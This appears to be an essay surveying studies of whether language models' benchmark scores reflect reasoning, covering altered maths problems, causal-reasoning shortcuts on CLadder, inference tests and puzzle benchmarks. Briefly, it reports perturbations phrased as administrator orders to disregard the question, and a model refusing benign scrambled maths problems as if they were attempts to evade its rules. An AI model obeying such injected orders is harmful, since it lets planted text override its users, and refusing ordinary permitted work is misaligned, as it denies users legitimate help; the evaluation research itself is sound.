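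The error in another example is harder to excuse. Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the question asks what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The stated prices are current, so he should pay $291. o1-preview reduced every price by 10% and answered $261.90, which is what he would have paid a year earlier.

In March 2026, researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant remarks, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new remarks for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, of which 945 were usable. On all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each remark might reasonably affect the answer, and it classified only 117 as irrelevant. On those 117 questions,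 accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

The sample of 117 questions is small, but it is large enough to detect a 30-point fall in accuracy. At 95% accuracy, the standard error is about 2 points, so the test could have missed a fall of 3 or 4 points.

The judging is a more serious problem. GPT-5.5 accepted 12% of the remarks, while Claude Opus, as a second judge, accepted 36%. Their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results were the same with either judge, but both are language models. If a model tends to treat every number as relevant, it will also tend to judge misleading remarks relevant, and the filter will remove the questions that models get wrong.

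One of the rejected remarks was "though last month they were on sale for €12 each". Most people would ignore last month's price if the question gave the current one. The remark closely resembles the inflation question that o1-preview got wrong, so a strict filter might have removed one of the clearest failures in the original study. Human ratings, and human scores on the same questions, would be a better check. McCoy and colleagues collected human scores for HANS.

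Ambiguity also can't explain why some models did so much worse than others on the same questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave two small models eight worked examples showing how to get the right answer by ignoring an irrelevant remark. Llama 3 8B still did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. These models probably had a habit of using every number in the question, which works on most school problems. The 2026 replication makes that explanation much less convincing for GPT-4o and later models.

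### Newer models on the same 100 problems

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the same 100 GSM8K problems in seven ways, at five levels of severity. A language model wrote the changes, and automatic checks rejected those that altered the meaning when they weren't supposed to, leaving 4,473 questions. The table gives results for six kinds of change that leave the correct answer unchanged. Scores are accuracy in per cent, weighted towards questions whose text changed more.

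| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Spelling errors and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Different layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Extra background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

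Adding irrelevant sentences lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 21 points, but it hardly affected o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash (both released in 2025) and did not affect Phi-4-mini. All four models answered the same questions, so the difference must come from the models. General ability alone doesn't explain it, because Phi-4-mini scored lowest on the unaltered questions.

Conflicting instructions lowered every model's score, but they also changed the task. At the higher levels, the added text is an order to disregard the question or is written as if it came from an administrator. A model that obeys may be insecure or too compliant, but its answer is weak evidence of whether it can do the calculation.

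The seventh kind of change made the questions unanswerable, so the right response was to point out the problem. All four models did this for at least 92% of questions with missing information. When a question had an impossible premise, Phi-4-mini pointed it out 47% of the time. The other three models did so only 7% or 8% of the time and otherwise calculated an answer.

The prompt asked for a final number, which may have discouraged objections, though it didn't prevent the models from objecting to missing information. A model that calculates correctly from a false premise applies the rule too readily. This is a weakness, but a different one from failing to follow the arithmetic.

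At the highest severity level, average accuracy fell from 98% to 65% for o4-mini and from 94% to 46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, mainly because that level included the impossible questions. Both models kept at least 80% of their original accuracy at every level of paraphrase, noise, layout, irrelevant sentences and background, so the lower averages don't show that the models break down whenever a problem changes enough.

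### New stories with the same numbers

Changing a question's story but keeping its numbers avoids making the arithmetic harder. Kirtane, Khanna and Relan did this in *MathRobust-LV* (2025) with 130 competition problems, mostly at high-school level. They had Claude and Gemini models write four new versions of each problem, with different wording and variable names, then checked the results by hand. GPT-5's score went from 97.7% to 96.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 96.1% to 96.4%. Most open models lost 2 to 6 points. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did worst, falling from 75.4% to 63.8%.

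With 130 original problems, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so many of the individual drops could be due to chance. GPT-5's drop amounts to one problem. The overall pattern of drops is harder to attribute to chance, but it has the same weakness as in GSM-Symbolic, because every model answered the same original problems.

It is also surprisingly difficult to rewrite a problem without changing it. In the example that Kirtane and colleagues use to explain their method, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali got 4x more dogs or if x of Nate's dogs went to Denali. This gives

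(16 + 4x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x)

and x is 5. In the new version, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies, and the ratio of first editions to signed copies would be the same if Alice acquired 4y more first editions or if Bob gave her y signed copies. But signed copies are not necessarily first editions. Read literally, the gift leaves Alice with 16 first editions, so the right side becomes 16/(12 − y) and y is 8. The expected answer is still 5. A careful model could therefore lose a mark by following what the question actually states.

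Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, made larger changes to the 100 GSM8K problems, such as turning a plague that infects people into a rumour that spreads. People checked every altered question and rejected about 4%. Across 14 models, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy averaged 2.3 points lower on the remaining 685 questions than on the originals. Singh and colleagues also report larger falls, of 4.0 points in their main results and 12.0 points with their strictest settings.

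The difference comes from a filter based on three other models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, which first answered all the new questions. With the strictest settings, the researchers discarded every question that all three got right, which left 111 of the 685. In their main results, they discarded such questions unless the wording was moderately similar to the original. They did not filter the originals this way. Removing the questions that three models all solve makes any test harder, even without rewriting, so 2.3 points is the best estimate of the effect of the new stories.

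Even that figure includes some changes in difficulty. In one problem, a shopper with $1,100 spends all but $11. In a new version, she is left with 1% of her money as change, so the model must first work out that this is $11. The new version also says she "spent $1100", which conflicts with her having any of it left. The intended calculation is the same, but it is harder to find.

The researchers found similar faults in GSM-Symbolic. One variant asks what six fish would sell for in total but gives the weights of only the first, second and last. If every variant from such a template has this fault, it affects 1% of the benchmark and could lower each model's score by up to one percentage point.

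In the same study, Singh and colleagues report that models sometimes gave the original answer to altered questions like the following, which is better evidence of copying than any of the averages. A GSM8K problem mixes two drinks, one of which is four-sixths water, and the answer is 14 litres of water. A faulty rewrite changed four-sixths to 60%, which makes the answer 13.4 litres. An arithmetic slip would rarely produce exactly 14. A model that gives that answer may have remembered the problem, or recognised the type and filled in the usual fraction.

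### Problems in code

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) changes the text of problems without changing the mathematics. It applies 13 transformations to the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the school competition used in several experiments on reinforcement learning. Some are mild, such as writing "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Others reverse the letters of every word, alternate the letters of two different problems, or write the text in a zigzag across a grid. When the text needs decoding, the prompt explains how.

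| Model | Average fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 47% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Golikov and colleagues attribute Claude's result mainly to refusals. Safety training may have taught the model to treat scrambled text as an attempt to get round its rules. A refusal may be a serious fault in a product, but it is not an error in reasoning.

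The researchers' own comparisons suggest that much of the problem is reading the altered text, although they conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to standard text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when they wrote the 2024 problems back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when they wrote them up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so only the decoding can have become harder. The open models did relatively well when the changes replaced whole words, and worst when they broke words into separate letters. Tokens often contain several letters, so a language model has to do extra work to rearrange individual characters.

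The researchers describe the decoding as trivial for a person with pen and paper, but it is still an extra step where a model can make mistakes. If a model copies each character correctly with probability 0.995, it has only a 22% chance of copying a 300-character problem without a mistake. Some mistakes would be harmless, but a wrong digit would change the problem. Decoding also uses tokens, and the benchmark counted answers over 32,000 tokens as wrong. It would help to ask each model for the decoded text first, then compare its accuracy on correctly decoded problems with its accuracy on the originals.

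In another experiment, the researchers avoided this difficulty by giving the models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. All the open models they tested, which had 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem than when they received it alone. The models had nothing to decode, and the earlier problems were irrelevant to the last one, so this result is better evidence that the models' procedures depend on context. However, some answers again reached the length limit, which was 128,000 tokens in this experiment.

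### Larger puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 Apple study of reasoning models, changed the size of puzzles instead of their wording. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The same short procedure works for any number of disks, so a model that follows it should apparently solve large puzzles as well as small ones. The models solved small puzzles but failed completely on larger ones, even when the prompt contained the procedure.

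Critics replied that the models had to write out every move. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks, 1,023 for 10 and 32,767 for 15. If a move takes about ten tokens, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows at most 6,400 moves, enough for 12 disks but not for 13. The critics also found that models could write a short program that produced the right moves for larger puzzles. A model that can write such a program has the procedure in a usable form, even if it can't carry out thousands of steps itself.

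The models also began to fail on puzzles small enough to fit within the length limit, so the limit doesn't explain every failure. Rare mistakes might explain these failures, since each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. With a 99.9% chance of getting each move right, a model would solve 77% of puzzles with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and under 2% with 12.

In a second puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be together without their partner. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, but the study included such cases and counted the models' answers as failures. A later replication used only solvable versions, and reasoning models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. It also found that models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when they could give the moves in stages, so output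 limits were not the only cause of the original failures.

These objections do not apply to one comparison from the Apple study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but not the river crossing with three pairs, which is solvable in 11. Neither the number of moves nor the length limit can explain that failure. The river crossing may be rarer in training data, as the researchers suggest. But it also has no comparably simple procedure and requires some trial and error, so familiarity and difficulty again changed together.

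These models are all old now. Some of the 2026 proofs took long searches, so a limit of a few thousand moves in 2025 is weak evidence of how long a current system can keep working.

### When the inference holds

A lower score is good evidence of reliance on a cue only if the alteration changed nothing else that affects the answer. The simplest check is to give both versions to people. If their accuracy stays the same while a model's falls, the drop probably comes from the model. A second model can also serve as a check. For example, o4-mini was not affected by the sentences that led GPT-4o mini to wrong answers. But two models may share a tendency that people don't have.

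The comparison also needs enough distinct original problems. Fifty variants of one template mostly show how a model handles that template, so generating more variants can't make up for having only 100 originals. Refusals, answers cut off by a length limit and answers in the wrong format need separate counts, because each can lower a score without any mistake in reasoning.

We can then use the wrong answers to check whether the suspected cue caused the drop in score. If a model is told that five of Oliver's kiwis were small and answers 185 instead of 190, the remark almost certainly caused the mistake. If it answers 180 or 200, it probably made an ordinary mistake. A 10-point drop in which nearly every new mistake matches the cue is better evidence that the model relies on that cue than a 30-point drop with no pattern.

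Even under these conditions, a lower score supports only a limited conclusion. A model that could only repeat remembered answers would score close to zero on questions with new numbers, because the right answers have changed. Gemma 2 9B had one of the larger falls in GSM-Symbolic, 8 points, but still got 79% of the altered questions right. The fall may mean that it relied on familiar details for some questions, but for most of the others it must have had a method that worked with numbers it had not seen in that problem before.

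## Do high benchmark scores show reasoning?

A high score shows that a model got its answers by reasoning only if no easier method leads to the same score. BERT's 84% on MNLI doesn't show reasoning, because a model could reach that score by relying on word overlap. Researchers therefore look for signs of such shortcuts.

Researchers have four main ways to check whether a high benchmark score shows reasoning. They can delete information that the answer depends on and see whether the model still gets it right. They can train a simple model on surface features of the questions to see how high a score those features can produce. They can write new questions that no model has seen. They can also test the model on an independent benchmark of the same skill, where cues specific to the original should stop working.

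Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used all four checks on CLadder, a benchmark of causal reasoning. They conclude that current models most likely score well by exploiting surface patterns learned from CLadder data. They have very good evidence that such patterns exist, but much weaker evidence that the best models depend on them.

### A generator with habits

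CLadder, released in 2023, is a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. It selects one of ten question types, a causal graph (a list of which variables affect which) and a set of probabilities. It then turns these into a short story in English and calculates the right answer. Because the program can generate new questions, it seemed to solve the problem of models memorising a fixed test. Researchers have used its data in more than 20 other evaluations.

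Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 55.5% on them, close to chance, while GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% when it could reason before answering.

Many of the questions about treatment effects state how often an outcome occurs with and without the treatment, then ask whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. If 60% of treated patients recover and 40% of untreated ones do, the answer is yes. If the question asks about "less likely" instead, the answer is no. Comparing these two numbers and checking whether the question says "more" or "less" gives the right answer to nearly all such questions, including some that supply as many as seven probabilities.

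Comparing overall outcomes with and without a treatment is the correct calculation if nothing else influences both the treatment and the outcome, but it can fail if something does. Suppose a treatment raises recovery from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 30% to 40% in severe ones, and doctors give it mainly to patients with severe cases. If 80% of treated patients have severe cases and 80% of untreated patients have mild ones, overall recovery is 50% with the treatment and 70% without it. The treatment helps both groups, but the overall figures make it look harmful. Questions like this, where the comparison gives the wrong answer, would be conflict examples, and CLadder seems to contain few of them.

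CLadder's questions about collider bias have an even simpler pattern. Collider bias arises when two unrelated things both contribute to a third. If talent and hard work each help people get into a school, the two may be correlated among its pupils even though neither affects the other. Each question describes such a correlation and asks whether it means that one thing affects the other. The answer is always no, or always yes if the question asks whether one does *not* affect the other, so a model can answer correctly by checking only for the word "not".

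### How far surface features go

To measure how well such patterns predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They gave it only simple features of each question, such as its length, its first, second and last probabilities, whether the first probability was larger than the second, and whether words such as "increase" or "not" appeared. The forest scored 86.8% on questions it had not trained on.

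Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on CLadder's public questions and answers. Before this training, the models scored between 52% and 64% on the new questions. All four exceeded 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000. Clarke and colleagues think that models of such different sizes would not have improved at about the same rate if they had been learning to reason. This argument is suggestive at best, because the correct formulas are short enough that a small model might learn them too.

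When a simple model scores high on a benchmark, any score up to that level could come from surface cues instead of reasoning. The table compares the percentage scores of the forest and two OpenAI models on some of the question types.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5, direct answer | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment effect | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
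| Effect on those treated | 99.0 | 81.6 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| All ten types | 86.8 | 81.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 |

The overall scores put a limit on how closely GPT-5.5 could have been following the forest's cues. Let B be the forest's accuracy, A the language model's accuracy, and c the language model's accuracy on the questions that the forest gets wrong. Even if the language model is right on every question that the forest gets right,

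c ≥ (A − B)/(1 − B)

For GPT-5.5 with reasoning, this is (0.947 − 0.868)/0.132, or about 0.60. The model therefore correctly answered at least about 60% of the examples the forest got wrong, whereas a model that only followed the same cues would have answered none of them correctly. GPT-5.5 without reasoning scored below the forest, so the formula gives no positive lower bound for it.

The results by question type also suggest that the models don't rely mainly on the cues that Clarke and colleagues found. Deterministic counterfactuals are questions about what would have happened in a story where causes fix their effects with certainty. The forest did no better than chance on these, while both models with reasoning scored above 93%. Collider bias should be the easiest type for a model that has learned CLadder's patterns, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.7% and GPT-5.2 with reasoning only 58.6%. The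 models may still use other cues that the forest's features don't capture.

An earlier search had missed these patterns altogether. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, tried to predict the answers to 19 benchmarks from simple features, mostly counts of words and word pairs. They measured success by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance)

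which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On nine of the benchmarks it exceeded 0.2, their threshold for a detectable pattern. CLadder was among the benchmarks least open to shortcuts, according to Clarke and colleagues. But the forest's 86.8% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.74, which would be among the highest values in the earlier study.

The two results are probably compatible, because word counts ignore order. A question that gives 40% and then 60% has nearly the same counts as one that gives 60% and then 40%, so a model that adds up weighted counts can't detect whether the first or second number is larger. If a simple model fails to predict the answers, that rules out only the cues it can represent.

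Pacchiardi and colleagues also checked whether language models were using the cues, by comparing their accuracy on questions the simple model got right with their accuracy on those it got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the questions the simple model got right. The researchers call this inconclusive because those questions may have been easier. All the models also date from early 2024 or before.

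### Deleting what the answer needs

Clarke and colleagues next deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background, the causal graph or both lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Formal causal reasoning requires the graph, because the same probabilities can be consistent with different causal effects. The researchers therefore conclude that the models were probably not using formal causal reasoning.

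However, the deletion leaves a lot of evidence about the graph. If a question gives only recovery rates with and without a treatment, it is natural to assume that no other factor matters. If it gives separate rates for mild and severe cases, severity is probably part of the graph. The answer is strictly uncertain without the graph, but someone forced to answer yes or no would usually choose the same answer as before. The small drop therefore shows that the graph rarely changes the answer in CLadder, which is a weakness of the benchmark, but not that models ignore the graph when they have it.

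In a harsher test, the researchers removed the first probability, the second, or all of them. They expected accuracy to fall to 50%, because the questions no longer contained enough information to calculate the answer. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

But partial information can support a good guess. If 90% of patients recover without treatment and the recovery rate with treatment is missing, the treatment probably doesn't raise the rate. Suppose both rates are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the remaining rate is x, the best guess about which is larger is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is greater. A model with no exposure to CLadder could therefore average 75% by guessing this way, 25 points above chance.

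The calculation applies only to questions that depend on comparing two numbers, and it can't explain correct answers after all the numbers are removed. A model that reasons correctly should still get collider-bias questions right without the numbers, because neither variable affects the other whatever their correlation. On the remaining questions, a model without the numbers has to guess from the story or the wording, so learned patterns are a plausible explanation for its correct answers. Clarke and colleagues could test this by comparing the models' scores with the score of the best guess that the remaining text allows, instead of with 50%.

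They also removed one token at a time from questions that ask how likely an outcome is overall. On one question, GPT-5.2 was right in all 100 runs, but removing "hard" from "hard-working" reduced its accuracy to about zero. On an almost identical question, it was right only 8% of the time, and removing any of several tokens raised this to nearly 100%. A reliable procedure would not be this sensitive to single tokens. However, the experiment seems to have used GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which scored 74.9% on this question type, compared with 99.1% with reasoning. The instability may therefore affect only answers given without written steps.

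### Memorised questions and learned patterns

Contamination can help a model by letting it memorise particular questions and their answers, or learn patterns that run through everything a generator produces. Memorised answers do not help with newly written questions, but the patterns still help if those questions come from the same generator, as the random forest's results showed.

Memorisation was the main worry about the public GSM8K problems. In *A careful examination of large language model performance on grade school arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and others compared models' scores on these problems with their scores on GSM1k, a new set written to match them. Some models did worse on the new problems. According to Clarke and colleagues' summary, the gap tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate the original examples. This is evidence of memorisation because both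 sets contain the same type of problem, whereas GSM-Symbolic also made the arithmetic somewhat harder.

The same comparison on CLadder suggests that memorised answers contribute little to current scores. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.7% on the newly generated questions and between 94.1% and 95.2% on the four public sets, and the differences were not statistically significant. Two of the public sets give many stories effects in opposite directions, so a model that had memorised the effects in one set would make mistakes on the other. GPT-5.5 scored 94.2% and 94.5% on these two sets.

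Learned patterns are harder to rule out. Copies of CLadder's data are in many public repositories, and most developers don't disclose what their models trained on. Clarke and colleagues also cite *CausalARC* (2025), in which Maasch, Kalantari and Khezeli noted that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style output without being asked. This suggests that o4-mini, at least, had been exposed to CLadder. But newer models have generally had more opportunity for exposure and are also more capable, so either could explain the rise in CLadder scores over time.

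Changing benchmark questions in ways that the original generator never did can help separate reasoning from reliance on correlations. *RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) introduces an automatic method for this and applies it to CLadder, GSM8K and two code benchmarks. For a mathematics problem, the method starts with a short program that calculates the answer. It then changes the program, runs it to get the new answer, and has a language model describe the change in words. To catch mistakes, the language model also turns the new question back into code, which must produce the same answer as the changed program.

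Scores fell on all four benchmarks, and Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models partly relied on recall. But some of their changes add steps to the questions, so this inference has the same weaknesses as those drawn from other altered benchmarks.

### Models at chance on CounterBench

For the transfer test, Clarke and colleagues used CounterBench, an independent benchmark of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. If models that score high on CLadder had learned general causal reasoning, they should also score high on CounterBench. But all nine runs of OpenAI models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 50.3%.

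The random forest scored 79.1%, so surface features can predict many of CounterBench's answers too. Fine-tuning on 4,000 CLadder examples also raised the open models from about 50% to between 59% and 72%. These results count against Clarke and colleagues' main conclusion. If GPT-5.5 had got its high CLadder score by using the same patterns as the forest and the fine-tuned models, it should have scored above chance on CounterBench as well. The researchers acknowledge that the leading models don't seem to use the same transferable features.

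Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) got very different scores in *The Illusion of What If*. The six leading models they tested on CounterBench had accuracies between 76.7% and 85.7%. GPT-5.5 scored 83.6%, more than 30 points higher than in either of the runs by Clarke and colleagues. A gap that large for the same model probably comes from differences in the prompt, the scoring or the version of the benchmark. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers and used a set of 1,200 questions that they call "CounterBench Alpha".

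Their models may have scored near 50% because they gave nearly the same answer to every question. If half the right answers are "yes", a model that always answers "no" scores 50%, however capable it is. Counting each model's yes and no answers would test this. It would also help to check how the scoring program read the answers, and to solve a sample of questions by hand to verify the labels. Randomly scrambled labels are an unlikely cause, because the forest could not have predicted 79% of them. Until someone makes these checks, the scores near 50% are poor evidence that causal reasoning fails to transfer.

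The higher scores don't show that it succeeds, either. If both groups used comparable questions, the earlier formula guarantees only that GPT-5.5 correctly answered at least 21% of the questions the forest got wrong, which is less than guessing would achieve. CounterBench would need a breakdown by question, like the one Pacchiardi and colleagues used, to show whether the models do better than the surface features allow.

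### Sentences with missing words

A study of natural language inference provides a clearer test of memorisation. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from MNLI sentence pairs, among other changes, and tested eight language models. They measured the share of its above-chance performance that each model kept:

R = 100 × (score after the change − chance)/(original score − chance)

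OLMo 3 32B, for example, scored 89.3% on the original pairs. Chance is 33.3% because there are three labels, so its R of 70 corresponds to about 73% accuracy without nouns. The seven models that answered directly had R values between 36 and 70 on MNLI, but only between 14 and 29 on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models.

If memorisation explained this robustness, models should be more robust on text they had seen in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public collection of pretraining text closely related to OLMo 3's. They found the premises of 72% of the items in ANLI's first round but only 21% of the items in MNLI, although models were much more robust on MNLI. Within each benchmark, models were no more robust on items whose premises appeared in the collection than on the rest.

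They then built 368 new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models wrote most of the hypotheses, either in MNLI's style or with instructions to avoid its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels. The table gives the range across the tested models.

| | MNLI style | Without the known cues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on complete sentences | 98–100% | 93–98% |
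| R with nouns removed | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| R with only nouns and verbs left | 42–59 | 62–74 |

The models had not seen any of these pairs, yet they performed about as robustly on the MNLI-style ones as on MNLI itself, which is good evidence against memorisation. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the difference between the two styles to dataset cues, partly because the difference reverses when they remove function words such as "not" and "never", which carry many of those cues.

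The reversal is weaker evidence of shortcuts than it seems, because negation is also part of a sentence's meaning. Take the premise "The minister resigned on Monday" and the hypothesis "The minister did not resign". Without their nouns, the sentences still conflict. With only nouns and verbs left, the hypothesis becomes "minister resign", which follows from the premise, so even a model that fully understood both sentences would give the wrong label. The hypothesis "The minister stayed in office" contains no negation, so removing function words changes it less and removing nouns changes it more. The pattern in the table could therefore appear even in a model that used no shortcuts.

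Removing the premise is a better test because any remaining performance must come from the hypothesis or prior knowledge. Without the premise, models kept 26% to 51% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, by a measure that ignores any general preference for one answer. They can evidently use cues in the hypothesis when they have nothing else. But this doesn't show that they use those cues when the premise is available, and their high accuracy on complete sentences without the known cues shows that they usually don't need them.

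Prior knowledge can also keep scores high. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes-or-no questions, models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the passages containing the evidence. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer. The models had probably learned the biomedical facts in pretraining. Answering from prior knowledge instead of the evidence is a different problem from relying on a spurious cue.

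Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, had an R of 43 on MNLI and 38 on ANLI, so the large difference between the benchmarks almost disappeared. This result comes from one model and 400 items per task, but it fits the CLadder results, where the same model's answers often changed greatly when it could reason first.

### Private generators and better baselines

Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping both a generator and its data private. Models could not then learn the generator's particular patterns in training. They could still use cues learned elsewhere, such as comparing the two most prominent numbers. The generator should therefore include questions on which the likely cues fail, such as questions about treatments that doctors give mainly to severe cases.

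Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Clarke and colleagues found several of CLadder's patterns by reading its code, which outsiders could not have done with a private generator. An independent auditor with access to the code would help. If nobody can keep a generator private, Clarke and colleagues recommend always reporting the score of a simple model trained on the public data. On CLadder, that would mean comparing language models with the forest's 87% instead of 50%.

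Scoring explanations can also make it harder to succeed by guessing yes or no. Wang and colleagues use this approach in WhatIfBench, a set of 220 open-ended questions about what would follow if some fact were different. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.6%, while answers that only restated the question scored about 6%. But half the score depends on whether the response clearly expresses the causal links that a grading model extracts from it, not on whether those links are true, so a model could earn credit in that half for a coherent but false story.

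A private generator stays useful only as long as its questions do not leak. Testing a hosted model sends the questions to the developer's servers, but normally not the answers. If the answers leaked too, even a small sample could be enough to spoil the test. In one case, 2,000 public CLadder examples raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter model from 52% to over 80%.

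## What scores to expect on reasoning evaluations

The three views of what models learn lead to different expectations about scores. We can compare these expectations for familiar public tests, altered versions of those tests, new problems with checkable answers, and open-ended work.

### What each view predicts

On a familiar public test, cues point to the right answers about as often as they did in training, so every view predicts a high score. An altered version of the test can distinguish between the views if it is equally hard. The first view predicts new errors wherever the change breaks the link between a cue and the right answer, the second predicts almost no new errors, and the third predicts them mainly on rare and difficult items.

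Fresh problems have to come from a new source, because new questions from an old generator contain the same cues. On such problems, the statistical view predicts that models will score little better than a simple baseline. The second view predicts that scores will depend on how hard the problems are, not on how familiar they look. The third view predicts uneven scores that rise sharply when the model can make many attempts and something checks them.

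Open-ended work has no answer key to check a model's steps against. Suppose a project takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. Without checking, its chance of completing the project is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If a check catches every mistake and the model gets up to three attempts per step, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999 per step and about 98% for the whole project. Supporters of the second view can accept this arithmetic, but they would expect a model that reasons well to notice many of its own mistakes, which would keep the gap between checked and unchecked work small.

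| Evaluation | Models learn the statistics of a task | Varied training produces working reasoning | Models mix partial procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar public test | High | High | High |
| Altered version, equally hard | Large fall wherever a cue breaks | Almost no fall | Small fall, mostly on rare and difficult items |
| Fresh problems, checkable answers | Close to a simple baseline | High unless the problems are very hard | Uneven, but high with many attempts and a check |
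| Open-ended work | Poor | Close to checkable work of the same difficulty | Clearly lower than checkable work |

Leading models now score high on familiar tests, but we can't use those scores to choose between the views. Models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge, when the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) presented a harder test, called Humanity's Last Exam, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now lists that exam, MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME as "legacy" evaluations in *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

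On altered mathematics tests, the statistical view fits the scores of small models from 2024 better than those of later models. GPT-5's score fell by less than one point when Kirtane and colleagues gave competition problems new stories. The open mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026 are even stronger evidence against the statistical view, though they are consistent with both other views.

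### SimpleBench and its trick questions

Some researchers built tests to expose reliance on learned patterns. SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks, which people with a high-school education can usually answer. Its developers reported that people averaged 83.7%, while the best model they had tested, Claude Fable, scored 81.9%. They have since struck out the claim that people outperformed every model, presumably because a newer one has passed the human average.

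The 1.8-point human lead was already too small to mean much. A score of 81.9% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The human average also comes from only nine people. If their individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average would be uncertain by roughly another 3 points.

SimpleBench's developers still write that memorised knowledge and approximate retrieval of reasoning are not always enough to answer basic questions. That may be true, but the scores no longer show a difference between models and people, who also missed about one question in six. Comparing their mistakes would be more informative. If models' wrong answers are mostly the ones that would be correct for the familiar version of a puzzle, and people's are more scattered, the models probably still rely on the familiar version.

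### The ARC-AGI series

François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests to measure general reasoning instead of memorised knowledge. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. Rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering one answer doesn't help with the next.

A narrow method can do fairly well on ARC-AGI-1. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles alone, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the public test puzzles, and Vakde points out that every concept those puzzles need also occurs in the training puzzles. The same network scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles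 by searching for short programs, without a neural network. Because such simple methods do badly on ARC-AGI-2, a high score there is harder to attribute to a narrow method.

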